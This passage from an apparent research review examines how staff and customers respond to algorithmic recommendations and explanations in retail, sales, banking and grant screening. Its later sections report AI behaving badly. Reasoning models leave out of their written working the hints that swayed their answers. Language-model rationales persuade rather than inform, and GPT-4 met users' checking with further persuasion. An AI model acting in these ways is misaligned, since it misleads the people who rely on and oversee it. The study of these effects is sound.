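DeStefano and colleagues limit their finding to decisions that people see as highly uncertain. Nobody can be sure which handbag will sell in which store, and even a good decision can turn out badly, so a planner whose override leads to a stockout can blame bad luck. The factory workers at Siemens faced much less uncertainty because they could compare a suspected defect with a faultless circuit board.

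### Invented reasons

The researchers conducted 31 interviews with ten decision makers, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers to find out why planners preferred the opaque model. They identified two causes, one of which they call "overconfident troubleshooting". When the readable model's advice seemed odd, planners examined its reasoning. Because they could follow the rule, they felt able to say where it had gone wrong. They often made up a story connecting the inputs to the recommendation, and then overruled the model.

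In the handbag example, a planner who had expected to send four bags might see that the model recommends eight because ten sold last week. The planner remembers that it was a busy weekend for tourists, decides that those sales won't be repeated, and sends four. That explanation could be true, but the planner looked for it only because eight seemed too many, and planners can nearly always find some event to explain a good week. The planner understands how the model reached eight, but may not know why customers bought the bags or what they will buy next.

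The Chinese loan evaluators made better overrides when they saw the model's reasons, but they could check those reasons against about 70 facts about each applicant. A retail planner may have little to check them against beyond a memory of the weekend.

*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes a similar mistake. After a product runs out, staff tend to order less of it than the automated system proposes. The researchers attribute this to staff treating past sales as demand. If a store has five jars of a sauce and twelve customers want one, it sells five. Staff who conclude that demand was five will order too few and run out again. An explanation that showed only recent sales could make this mistake more likely.

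### Trust in colleagues

The other cause was that planners knew their peers had helped to develop and test the opaque model. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing", after the tendency of people who are unsure what to do to follow others who seem to know more. They think planners accepted the model's advice both because they couldn't scrutinize its reasoning and because people with the same knowledge and experience had worked on it.

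This is conviction without understanding, which respected colleagues also helped to build among clinicians who used TREWS and AI Consult. It can be reasonable, because if colleagues tested the model on past seasons and could have rejected it, their support is evidence that it works. But that evidence is about the model in general, so it can't help a planner decide which of today's recommendations is wrong. In Lee and See's terms, it may improve the calibration of trust but not its resolution.

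As with contested loan applications, persuading planners to accept the model's number helps the company only if that number is better than theirs in more than half of the cases where they give up an override. If a fault in the sales data brings that share below half, planners who trust their colleagues' work will go on accepting the model's advice just as readily.

Errors are easier to explain in a readable model. If a store closed for repairs in two of the past three weeks, a planner can see immediately why the three-week average is too low. With an opaque model, the planner would see only a low forecast. Acceptance would probably also rise if a company asked popular employees to help build a poor model.

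### How the two models differed

DeStefano and colleagues describe the models as similar in performance, but readability was not the only difference between them.

| | Readable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Weighted average of sales | Patterns found by machine learning |
| Period covered | 3 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Other information | None | Includes promotions and holidays |

Each of these differences could have affected how often planners accepted the advice. A planner who knows that a promotion starts on Friday has good reason to raise a forecast based only on past sales, but less reason to adjust one that already accounts for the promotion. A three-week average also moves a lot after one unusual week, so more of the readable model's advice may have looked strange. Some planners may also have thought that a three-week average was too crude for the job.

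Similar overall performance doesn't rule these explanations out, because two models can make the same number of errors in different situations. If the readable model's errors came mostly around holidays, when planners were expecting them, planners would have lost confidence in it faster. But overruling the readable model led to lower revenue, which counts against the idea that the extra overrides were mostly sensible. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that readability alone leads to better overrides, but weaker evidence that readability caused the bad ones.

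A cleaner test would give every planner the same opaque model. The company could explain the model's reasoning to a randomly chosen half of the planners and, in a separate random draw, tell half of all the planners that colleagues had helped to build it. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of understanding the model from the effect of trusting the people who built it.

### Feedback on results at Zara

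The Spanish fashion chain Zara got more managers to follow a model without explaining it to them. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines Zara's end-of-season clearance sales, in which one manager per country sets hundreds of prices, usually every week. In 2008 Zara developed a system that forecasts demand and recommends prices to maximize revenue. A pilot in two countries increased clearance revenue by 5.8%.

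After Zara introduced its pricing system more widely, managers followed only 61.0% of its recommendations during the winter sales of 2010 in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46.4% in countries where franchises ran them. Zara had expected managers to follow the recommendations because their bonuses depended on revenue. Managers often cut prices that the system recommended leaving alone.

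The managers were still using an older rule of thumb. They divided the remaining stock by the current rate of sales and lowered the price if the stock would outlast the clearance period. That clears the racks but may not earn the most money. For example, a store that can sell 80 of its 100 coats at 50 euros takes in 4,000 euros, but only 3,500 if it cuts the price to 35 euros and sells all 100. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* explains that managers paid attention to stock because they were used to weekly reports on it. The more weeks a product was likely to take to sell out, the more often they departed from the recommended price.

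Zara changed the system's screen twice. In summer 2011 the screen began to show each manager how much the clearance sale had earned so far, as a percentage of what the initial stock would have brought in at regular prices. This had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the advice. A manager who sees 42% may not know whether that is good or bad. In summer 2012 Zara added the manager's own figure for the same product group and week of the previous year. Compliance among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with managers of Zara's own stores.

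The franchise managers who had overridden the system most changed the most:

| Franchise managers, by earlier compliance | Change in compliance (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +15.3 |
| Second quarter | +5.5 |
| Third quarter | No clear change |
| Highest quarter | −4.7 |

Part of this pattern is probably regression to the mean. Managers who follow much less or much more of the advice than average in one period tend to move closer to the average in the next, even if nothing on the screen changes.

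The average rise is more convincing, but it doesn't come from a randomised experiment. Zara made each change in every country at once, and the researchers used managers of its own stores as the comparison group. Those managers had helped improve the system and may have responded to the new screen too. If they did, the true effect on franchise managers was larger than 9.5 points.

Managers of Zara's own stores helped improve the system, which might also help explain why they followed more of its advice to begin with. Peer involvement seems to have had a similar effect at Tapestry. But unlike franchise managers, the managers of Zara's own stores had to use the system, and they set their prices together at headquarters, so it is hard to say how much their involvement mattered.

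### Feedback is different from an explanation

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call the second change "interpretability", but it only made the revenue figure easier to interpret. The feedback showed managers how much they were earning with the prices they had chosen. They learned nothing new about how the model worked. An explanation would have included the reason the system recommended keeping the coats at 50 euros, which may have been that it predicted steady demand in January.

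Feedback can also correct a problem that explaining the forecast would not. A manager who wants to empty the racks may accept that 80 coats will sell at 50 euros and still cut the price to get rid of the other 20. This manager accepts the demand forecast but has a different goal from the one the system was designed for. Showing revenue next to last year's figure directs the manager's attention to Zara's goal.

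The system had always recalculated its revenue forecast when managers entered a different price. They could see that the forecast was lower for their price, and they often chose it anyway. The forecast would not have persuaded managers who doubted the model, because the model produced it. Managers can accept last year's revenue as fact whether or not they trust the system.

Still, the new figures didn't show what the recommended prices would have earned. When a manager overrode the system and beat last year's result, the figures couldn't show whether following it would have earned more. The study measured compliance, so it can't show whether managers got better at choosing when to override the system. The revenue measure did improve between the winter sales of 2010 and 2013 as compliance rose, but many other things could have changed in those three years.

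IESE Insight advises companies to make the logic behind recommendations clear. That may be good advice, but Zara's two changes didn't test it.

### What overrides cost and what they earn

To judge whether overrides are worthwhile, a company needs to know what would have happened without them. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes an experiment that Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran to find this out at a US car parts retailer. The company's algorithm used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to identify slow-selling products that stores should stop stocking. The company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the products.

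In a 12-month experiment covering more than 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in other, randomly chosen stores. Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable than stores that followed the algorithm exactly.

For products that were new to the market and still growing, however, the buyers' overrides increased profit by more than 23%. New products have little sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but buyers can get information from their suppliers. While a car is under warranty, dealerships get its replacement parts from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers know which parts are starting to fail before independent retailers do. The buyers' losses came from mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

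The company could therefore do better than either policy by accepting overrides only for new products. Suppose new products bring in a tenth of profit when stores follow the algorithm. Overrides that raise profit on those products by 23% would increase total profit by 2.3%, whereas accepting all overrides reduces it by 5.77%. The overrides on other products would therefore have to reduce profit on those products by about 9%.

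None of this required an explanation of the algorithm, and the experiment didn't test one, but it suggests what a useful explanation might contain. From a note that the forecast for a part rests on only two months of sales, the buyer would know that calling the supplier is worthwhile. A list of the inputs that lowered the forecast for a ten-year-old brake pad might only give the buyer something to dispute, as the readable rule seems to have done at Tapestry.

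The quality of overrides also varies at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that staff who intervene in its automated pricing can reduce profit, especially when a forecast made beforehand is unfavorable. A company could use such forecasts to select the least promising overrides for review and let the others through. This would depend on the quality of the forecasts, which could miss the private knowledge that makes some overrides valuable.

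Zalando has since automated more of its routine pricing work. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) reports that algorithmic pricing earned about 6% more profit than manual pricing during sales events, in experiments that lasted about a week on average. The company now uses the algorithm widely in its sales campaigns, and pricing teams concentrate on strategic oversight instead of calculating individual discounts.

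### The price of a simpler model

A company that wants staff to understand its model fully may have to accept a less profitable one. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, estimates the lost profit for a retailer deciding which customers should get a discount. The data come from a 2003 experiment in which a US retailer of durable goods mailed a $10 discount to a random subset of 176,961 households. Because the recipients were chosen at random, Zhang could estimate the profit that other ways of choosing them would have produced.

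Zhang required the simple policy to fit in one sentence that a sales representative could say to a customer. The sentence had to be the whole policy, with no hidden weights, so it couldn't misrepresent how the company made its decisions. The best version gave the discount to people who had been in the top half of Christmas spenders over the past two years but not in the top half of spring spenders. It also gave the discount to people in the bottom half of spenders during the previous year's holiday promotion.

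This policy, which fits in a single sentence, earned 23 cents less per customer than the best black-box model, a loss of 7.5%. It earned 38 cents more per customer than sending the discount to everyone, or about 60% of the black-box model's 61-cent gain over that baseline.

Zhang shows that a company earns more by searching its data directly for the most profitable one-sentence policy than by training a black-box model and then finding the sentence that best imitates it. The sentence that agrees with the model most often may differ from it on the few customers for whom the decision matters most.

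The 7.5% loss is an estimate for one promotion at one retailer more than twenty years ago, with a very strict limit on the policy's complexity. A policy with more conditions might lose less, though it would be harder to explain in a conversation. The size of the loss also depends on how much useful detail the data contain, since a black box has little advantage when a few facts predict most of what customers will do.

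Zhang designed these policies mainly so that companies could explain their decisions to customers, and employees had no chance to override them. If a company used a simpler model to help its staff, their overrides would have to make up for whatever performance the simpler model lost. At Tapestry, the planners did worse with the readable model even though it performed about as well as the opaque one.

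## Salespeople and financial advisers: how belief in the tool reaches the customer

In sales and financial advice, an operator's belief in a recommendation can change the outcome, unlike at Tapestry, where a planner's faith in a forecast had no effect on demand for handbags. The outcome depends on the customer, who decides whether to take a meeting, buy a product or make an investment. A salesperson who believes in a recommendation may call sooner, prepare better and sound more certain.

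Suppose a tool marks 20 of a salesperson's customers as likely to buy. A sceptical salesperson contacts ten of them and makes three sales, a rate of 30%. A convinced salesperson given the same list contacts all 20 and makes six sales at that rate, or eight if their enthusiasm raises it to 40%. Even a tool that picked the 20 customers at random could increase sales this way, as long as the extra calls didn't take time away from better prospects.

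A customer with a high score may buy only because the salesperson saw the score and tried harder. The score then looks accurate, which makes it harder to tell good advice from bad. A company could check by hiding a random selection of scores from its staff and seeing whether, among those customers, the high-scoring ones still buy more often than the low-scoring ones.

More sales aren't necessarily good for the customer either. A drug company gains when a doctor prescribes more of its product, but the patients may not benefit.

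### A sales tool fitted to the salesperson

Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, ran a field experiment with the sales force of a multinational pharmaceutical company. A control group worked as usual, a second group received a standard version of an AI tool, and a third received the same tool with an introduction tailored to each person's cognitive style. The researchers classed people broadly as adaptors, who prefer to work within established methods, or innovators, who prefer to change them.

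The researchers varied four features to suit these styles:

- work procedures
- decision-making authority
- training
- incentives

Explanations of the tool's recommendations were not among them.

The table shows results relative to the control group, taken from the Stockholm School of Economics press release *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent*. The last column divides the change in sales by the change in meetings.

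| | Meetings with doctors and other decision-makers | Sales | Implied sales per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tool | −20% | −20% | No change |
| Fitted tool | +40% | +16% | −17% |

So the same software helped or harmed sales depending on how the company introduced it. Interviews and other qualitative evidence from Krakowski and colleagues suggest that the standard version left salespeople with conflicting or unclear roles. For example, a salesperson used to choosing whom to visit might not know whether the tool's suggestion was an order.

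Sales per meeting fell with the fitted version, which suggests that the gain in sales came mainly from seeing more customers rather than from salespeople being more persuasive. Salespeople may still have become more persuasive, because the additional meetings may have been with less promising customers, which would lower the average. The gain in sales also grew over time, so some meetings may have led to sales later.

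Krakowski and colleagues analysed login records and found that fitting the tool to people changed how they used it, which contributed to the results. University of Geneva's *Human-Centered AI Enhances Performance Through Tailored Interaction* describes the change as increased use and attributes part of the gains to it, without giving a figure. The role of use is less certain than the main result, because the researchers assigned people to versions of the tool but not to levels of use, and a salesperson who is already doing well may log in more often. Logins also don't show whether people believe in the tool, since they can use it because their bonus depends on it.

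The experiment had no group that received the fitted procedures, authority, training and incentives without the AI. Some people might sell more under conditions that suit them, even without the tool. Because all four features changed together, a company also can't tell which ones it needs to copy. The experiment does show that a sales force can get large gains from an AI tool without any change to the tool's explanations.

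### A banker's name on the AI's advice

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment at a large German savings bank, comes closer to isolating the effect on the customer. It tested whether customers were more likely to follow AI advice when a banker had been involved in producing it.

The advice was about whether to invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans, using seven facts about each, such as the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation. It predicted defaults with 73% accuracy. Twenty-seven experienced bankers then assessed ten loans each, before and after seeing the AI's risk rating, which came without an explanation. Their recommendations matched the AI's about 59% of the time beforehand and 70% afterwards.

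The researchers chose ten loans to offer to customers. For each one, they took the most common advice that bankers had given after seeing the AI's rating and presented it as the advice of a single banker who had worked with an AI. In autumn 2021 they recruited customers at two branches and gave them 100 euros to invest or keep for each loan. A random draw decided which customers received the real payoff from one of their decisions. Customers decided first on their own and then again after seeing advice from either the AI or the banker with the AI. The analysis covered 45 customers who saw the AI's advice and 42 who saw the banker's.

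| | AI alone | Banker with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Customers following the advice, on four loans where it was identical | 68.3% | 79.2% |
| Average payoff from following all ten recommendations | 107 euros | 111 euros |

(The last row applies the researchers' payoff formula to the published loan terms. Keeping the money always pays 100 euros.)

The bankers added almost no information. They reversed two of the AI's ten recommendations, one correctly and one wrongly. They also changed six of its risk ratings, three in the right direction (such as a higher risk rating for a loan that later defaulted) and three in the wrong direction. The slightly higher payoff in the table comes from one lucky reversal on a loan with a high return. Across all the loans the bankers assessed, their final recommendations were about as accurate as the AI's.

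This is unsurprising, because the bankers had the same seven facts as the AI. They also advised a typical customer rather than a specific one, so they couldn't use personal details a real adviser might know, such as the customer's need for the money to pay for a new roof next spring.

Customers nevertheless followed the same advice about 11 percentage points more often when it came with a banker. After adjusting for differences between customers, Yang and colleagues estimated the effect at 15.5 points across all ten loans. But their statistical model gives each combination of loan and advice its own baseline, so it can't separate the effects of the banker and the advice on the six loans where the two groups saw different advice. The estimate effectively comes from the four loans where the advice was the same.

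Those four recommendations were all correct, so following them more often could only help. The field experiment therefore can't show whether a banker's involvement would have made customers just as willing to follow wrong advice.

### How the investments fared

Yang and colleagues report that payoffs were 44.92% higher with the banker. They calculated this by comparing logarithms of the payoff plus one euro, so the figure isn't the percentage increase in the money customers earned. Customers who invested in a loan that defaulted got nothing, and on a logarithmic scale the difference between nothing and 100 euros is nearly seven times the difference between 100 and 200. If customers kept 100 euros instead of losing it in 8 of every 100 decisions, that alone would produce a figure of about 45%, with an average gain of about 8 euros per decision.

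That gain also depends on the four loans for which the advice was identical and correct. Two of them defaulted, and customers who followed the advice kept their money.

Over all ten loans, the advice doesn't seem to have made customers richer. Across all groups in the experiment, the average decision was worth about 115 euros before the advice and 111 euros afterwards. Both versions of the advice were against a five-year loan to a self-employed borrower, which was repaid and would have turned 100 euros into 231. Investing in all ten loans would have paid about 112 euros on average, slightly more than following either set of recommendations. Cautious customers may still have preferred the advice, because it steered them away from two of the three loans that defaulted.

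### Information or persuasion

Customers might have followed the banker because they expected a human and an AI together to be more accurate. To test this, the researchers gave another 43 customers the combined advice but told them it came from a banker alone. These customers followed it about as often as those who knew about the AI, so that expectation can't explain much of the effect.

However, customers in both banker groups also read that the banker's pay was an incentive to act in the customer's interest, while those who got advice from the AI alone read nothing similar. Part of the effect could therefore have come from that reassurance.

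Yang and colleagues removed this difference in an online experiment with 87 participants, most of whom were younger than the bank's customers. Everyone saw the same ten recommendations, three of them wrong, and learned that the adviser was right about 70% of the time. Participants followed 71% of the advice when they thought it came from a banker using AI and 65% when they thought it came from an AI alone. The adjusted difference was 7 percentage points, about half the estimate from the bank.

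People who were unsure of their own decisions reported feeling more comfortable relying on the adviser when a banker was involved, but they did not rate the adviser's expertise significantly higher. The banker's involvement persuades customers but does not help them spot the three recommendations in ten that are wrong.

At the savings bank, the human made the AI's advice more convincing but no more accurate. A banker who approves whatever the AI suggests could have the same effect on customers. Human oversight, which the EU's AI Act treats as a safeguard, would then make customers more likely to trust errors that no human had checked.

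The study doesn't show that the bankers' conviction reached the customers, because no banker was present and customers knew only what a short description told them. They couldn't see that the bankers had often disagreed with the AI, or with each other. In a real meeting, an adviser might hesitate over a recommendation they don't believe in, and the customer might notice. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people took more advice from advisers who seemed confident, but they leave open whether a banker's confidence would strengthen the effect they found.

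Other experiments also suggest that people's response to advice depends on who they think contributed to it. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes one by Greiner and colleagues, in which people estimating Airbnb prices took more of an algorithm's advice when told it incorporated human expertise. At Tapestry, planners accepted more advice from a model their colleagues had helped build.

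The effect can also hurt a company. In a field experiment at a meal delivery platform, Zhang and Narayandas found that customer service agents who received AI-generated suggestions replied faster and left customers in a better mood. But customers who had already dealt with a chatbot became unhappy when the agent replied quickly, because they suspected they were still talking to a machine.

### Reasons shown directly to investors

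An investment company could also skip the adviser and give the AI's reasons directly to customers. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial at a leading French robo-adviser, a website that recommends portfolios automatically. Customers answered questions about their finances and goals, and the software recommended a risk score from 2 (15% of the portfolio in shares) to 10 (all of it in shares). They could accept that score or choose another.

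The trial covered 4,645 savings contracts over 105 days. Half of the experiment showed only the score. The other half also showed a bar chart of four factors: how long the customer planned to invest, how likely they were to need the money, their attitude to risk and their financial capacity.

Customers accepted the recommended score in 55.26% of contracts with the explanation and 54.63% without it. A rough calculation from these figures puts the true effect between a fall of about 2 percentage points and a rise of about 3.5. The explanation also made no reliable difference to how far customers departed from the recommendation or how often they looked at alternatives.

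The chart's design may be partly to blame. It accurately reflected how the software calculated scores, but it showed the average for everyone with the same score. A customer who scored 9 could see what a typical 9 looked like, but not which of their own answers had led to that score. Someone who had misread the question about when they would need the money would have had trouble noticing the mistake.

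Many customers also seem to have known what they wanted. Of those who rejected a recommendation of portfolio 8, nearly three-quarters chose portfolio 10, which held only shares. A reason for choosing portfolio 8 doesn't help someone who came to the site to buy shares. Customers on phones and first-time users accepted the recommendation more often, whether or not they saw the chart.

The trial included only customers who signed a contract, so it can't directly show whether the explanation drove people away or encouraged them to sign. The two groups were nearly the same size (2,291 contracts with the explanation and 2,354 without), which makes a large effect on signing unlikely if the company assigned users evenly. The researchers also didn't measure whether the recommended score was right for each customer. If it was too cautious for some of them, higher acceptance would not have been an improvement.

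A banker's involvement influenced savings-bank customers far more than reasons influenced the French investors, but the gap may reflect how different their decisions were. The savings-bank customers were choosing unfamiliar loans with money the researchers had given them, while the French investors were investing their own savings. A single trial that offered the same customers reasons, a human adviser or both would allow a fair comparison.

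### Reasons as something to talk about

Sales staff can repeat a model's explanation to the customer, which nurses and loan evaluators usually can't do. LinkedIn, which sells hiring and training products to companies, built a system that provides such explanations. *Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023) describes how the system predicts whether each existing customer will spend more or less at renewal. Account directors, who may be responsible for more than 60 customers, use the predictions to decide whom to contact first.

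In a focus group, sales staff had told the company that scores alone might not be enough, because they wanted to know the reasons and check them against what they knew about the customer. The system therefore lists reasons in plain language. In the researchers' mock example, the customer has hired 240 people in the past year, and the share of its recruiters' messages that get a reply has risen from 13% to 32% in a month. An account director can check these facts and also use them to open the conversation, by asking whether a company hiring so quickly needs more recruiting licences.

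These uses call for somewhat different lists. The software ranks reasons by how much they affected the score, removes those that overlap and can move up the ones that staff can act on. This makes sense for a list meant to help with a sales call. But if a factor such as the customer's past spending did most to raise the score, and the software replaces it with something better to talk about, the list becomes less faithful to the model's reasoning and less useful for catching the model's mistakes.

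In a six-month experiment, renewal bookings were 8.08% higher with the scores and reasons than without them. The comparison group had no scores, so the increase could have come entirely from calling the right customers first. *CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021) describes the software that writes the reasons and credits it with higher revenue, but that test also compared staff who had explained recommendations with staff who had no recommendations. LinkedIn employees wrote both this paper and the one reporting the six-month experiment, and both are about their own company's products. *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (2025) describes a later LinkedIn system that can write explanations using either templates or generative AI.

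No published field experiment appears to have given sales staff the same scores with and without reasons. LinkedIn could run one by showing every account director the scores and randomly hiding the reasons from half. Another group could see the scores and, in a separate panel, the customer facts used in the reasons, with no claim that those facts had affected the score. If that group sold as much as the group shown the reasons, the explanations would have helped by giving staff something to say, and it would hardly matter whether they described the model's reasoning.

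## Written explanations from language models: whether they inform or persuade

LinkedIn's software builds its reasons from facts that a separate model used. Many newer tools instead ask one language model for both the recommendation and the reasons. A language model's rationale doesn't have to add up to the model's score, as a feature attribution does. The model produces text piece by piece, each time adding something likely to follow what is already there. If the prompt asks for a decision and then a reason, the model has already written the decision when it starts on the reason, and the most likely continuation is an argument for that decision. For a refused loan, the argument may cite debt, whatever actually led to the refusal, because people usually mention debt.

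A language model that turns another model's attributions into prose may add an interpretation that the attributions don't support, such as that a late payment "suggests poor financial discipline". Suh et al. (2025) argue that careless use of language models for this purpose could worsen the known risks of explanations. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, cite tests by Martens and colleagues in which people found narratives more convincing than the underlying attributions in 93% of cases. The narratives also tended to improve people's understanding of the model's reasoning, but they didn't affect whether people agreed with the model.

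### How faithfully models state their reasons

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so the answer can depend on that working. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested whether the working mentions what influenced the answer. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Working that left out the hint tended to be longer than working that mentioned it.

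Newer models have replaced both of these, so the percentages may not apply to the tools operators use now. Faithfulness is also hard to measure. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a framework for checking whether existing measures of it are reliable. A bank could still run a version of the hint test on its own software by changing one fact in a few hundred old applications and counting how often the recommendation changes but the rationale doesn't mention that fact.

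An explanation that omits the real reason for a model's decision can lead people to trust the model when they shouldn't. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed this in 2020 with a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender. They wrote explanations that closely reproduced the model's predictions but used other, correlated facts about the defendant. Participants who knew about bail decisions were much more willing to trust the model when they saw these explanations than when they saw that it used race and gender. The explanations were sets of rules designed to mislead, but a language model's rationale could omit race and gender without anyone intending it. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones.

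An unfaithful rationale can still be useful if it draws attention to something worth checking, as the Duke nurses' own reasons for concern could. So whether a rationale helps depends partly on whether people check it.

### Screening health proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, a programme that runs competitions for socially useful ventures, tested AI recommendations with and without written reasons during its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. In the latest version of the results, from 2026, the recommendations improved screening decisions only when they came without written reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the written reasons led people to follow the AI more but suppressed productive overrides.

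*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 real proposals were good enough to go on to the next round. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, and the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale. If GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal, it also named the criteria that the proposal had failed.

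*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the consultancy Okoone's summary of the 2026 version, reports that screeners made the same decision as GPT-4 54% of the time with no AI and about 75% of the time with either kind of AI advice. So of every 100 decisions, the advice changed roughly 21 of the 46 in which a screener would otherwise have disagreed with the model.

Screeners agreed with both kinds of advice about 75% of the time, so the narratives can't have raised compliance much overall. They had most of their effect when the advice was to reject. Screeners with narratives passed fewer proposals that a panel of experts would have rejected (false positives), but they rejected substantially more that the panel would have passed (false negatives).

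If narratives persuade screeners to reject ten more proposals, five of which the panel would have passed, the number of correct decisions stays the same, but the programme is probably worse off. If a weak proposal gets through, someone in the next round spends an hour reading it, whereas a good proposal that fails the first screening is not read again.

### Objective and subjective criteria

The earlier working paper separates objective criteria from subjective ones. An objective criterion might be whether a team has built a prototype, and a subjective one might be whether the idea is original. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, narratives did not significantly change how often screeners followed the advice. When it recommended failing a proposal on subjective grounds, screeners followed the advice 12 percentage points more often with a narrative than without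 one.

One possible reason is that screeners can check a factual claim, such as that a team has no prototype, against the application. They have nothing to look up when the claim is that the idea lacks originality, and a fluent paragraph may then be more persuasive than their own vague impression.

Mouse-tracking data fit this account. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if they saw a narrative rationale. They may have used the rationale as a list of claims to check. But the researchers did not control how much anyone clicked, and screeners who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more to find support for their view. The clicks also don't show whether the overrides were right.

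The 2026 version concludes that narratives replaced independent checking with persuasive text. That is compatible with the clicking results if narratives reduced checking for most people but helped the few who still checked. The 2025 version also found that screeners followed the AI more when a narrative was persuasive and its verdicts on different criteria were consistent with each other. Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy here, because one model wrote all the verdicts and could repeat the same misreading in each.

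Expertise did not protect people from these effects, which were similar for the 72 experts and the 156 community screeners. However, the researchers counted employees, sponsors and reviewers of MIT Solve as experts, so an expert might know the competition well without knowing much about health care.

### How the conclusions changed

The researchers have drawn different conclusions from this experiment over time:

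| Version | AI advice compared with no AI | Narratives compared with black-box advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Screeners failed more proposals, by 9 percentage points | Screeners followed the AI more on subjective criteria |
| 2025 | Both kinds of advice improved decisions | Higher compliance, no better decisions |
| 2026 | Only black-box advice improved decisions | Higher compliance, fewer productive overrides, more false negatives |

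In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a conference version, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) emphasised that rationales influenced subjective judgements at every level of expertise. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* went further and described the narrative approach as particularly effective, on the grounds that screeners followed it more. That treats compliance as a benefit, although the main results did not show whether the advice was right.

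By 2025, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues were comparing the quality of decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reported that both AI groups did better than screeners working alone. The 2026 version no longer reports an improvement for the narrative group.

All three versions report that narratives made screeners follow the AI more, at least for some recommendations, and neither of the later two found that narratives led to better decisions than black-box advice. The claim that narratives cancel the benefit of the advice is less certain, because one group can show a statistically significant improvement and another just miss significance even if the two barely differ. The conclusion about the narrative group changed between versions, so its result may be close to the threshold for significance.

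A decision counts as "improved" if it matches the view of a panel of four experts, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have improved anyone's health. If the panel and GPT-4 both prefer conventional proposals, following GPT-4 will look like good judgement even when it means rejecting an unusual idea that would have worked. The 2025 version reports some evidence that narratives lead screeners to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

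The study also used only 48 proposals. Each received about 63 decisions, or roughly 21 per condition. If GPT-4 was wrong about 12 of the proposals, the finding on productive overrides would depend on 12 written rationales, and one or two unusually convincing ones could affect it substantially.

Black-box advice also worked better at Tapestry, because planners overruled the readable model too often. At MIT Solve, by contrast, screeners too readily accepted rejections that came with a rationale.

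### More persuasive wording

Marusich and colleagues varied the wording of written explanations. They recruited 320 people online and gave each 20 cases. Half predicted whether a student would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Some saw it alone, and others also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. To keep the advice the same while the wording changed, the researchers used only cases for which GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three styles of prompt.

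They also made the explanations hard to skip. The text appeared word by word, and participants could answer only once it was complete.

Narratives led people to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their accuracy did not change significantly, although the researchers had expected persuasive wording to reduce it. Persuasion should produce roughly this result when the model is right about 70% of the time, as GPT-4o was. If people follow both right and wrong advice 5 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by only 2 points, which this experiment could easily have missed.

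Further analysis suggested that the more persuasive narratives slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers treat these results as exploratory. The extreme version contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so its effects may not come from persuasiveness alone. Few companies would deliberately show such text to staff.

Participants learned the correct answer after every case. In the meta-analysis by Berger and colleagues, explanations seemed to work better with such feedback. Here the feedback did not make narratives useful, though 20 cases may be too few for participants to learn which kinds of reasons accompany bad predictions.

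People may also judge written reasons by the wrong features. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied the rationales that human forecasters wrote for their predictions. The text contained clues to accuracy, though the researchers' measures identified poor forecasters better than the very best ones. But people who rated the rationales gave too much weight to length. If operators read a language model's text the same way, longer rationales will impress them more, even though longer reasoning was more often unfaithful in Anthropic's test.

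Asking the model for further justification may not help either. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they tried to check its answers in the conversation, GPT-4 often responded with more persuasion. Because they were questioning the source of the advice, the consultants had no independent evidence unless they went back to the company's data.

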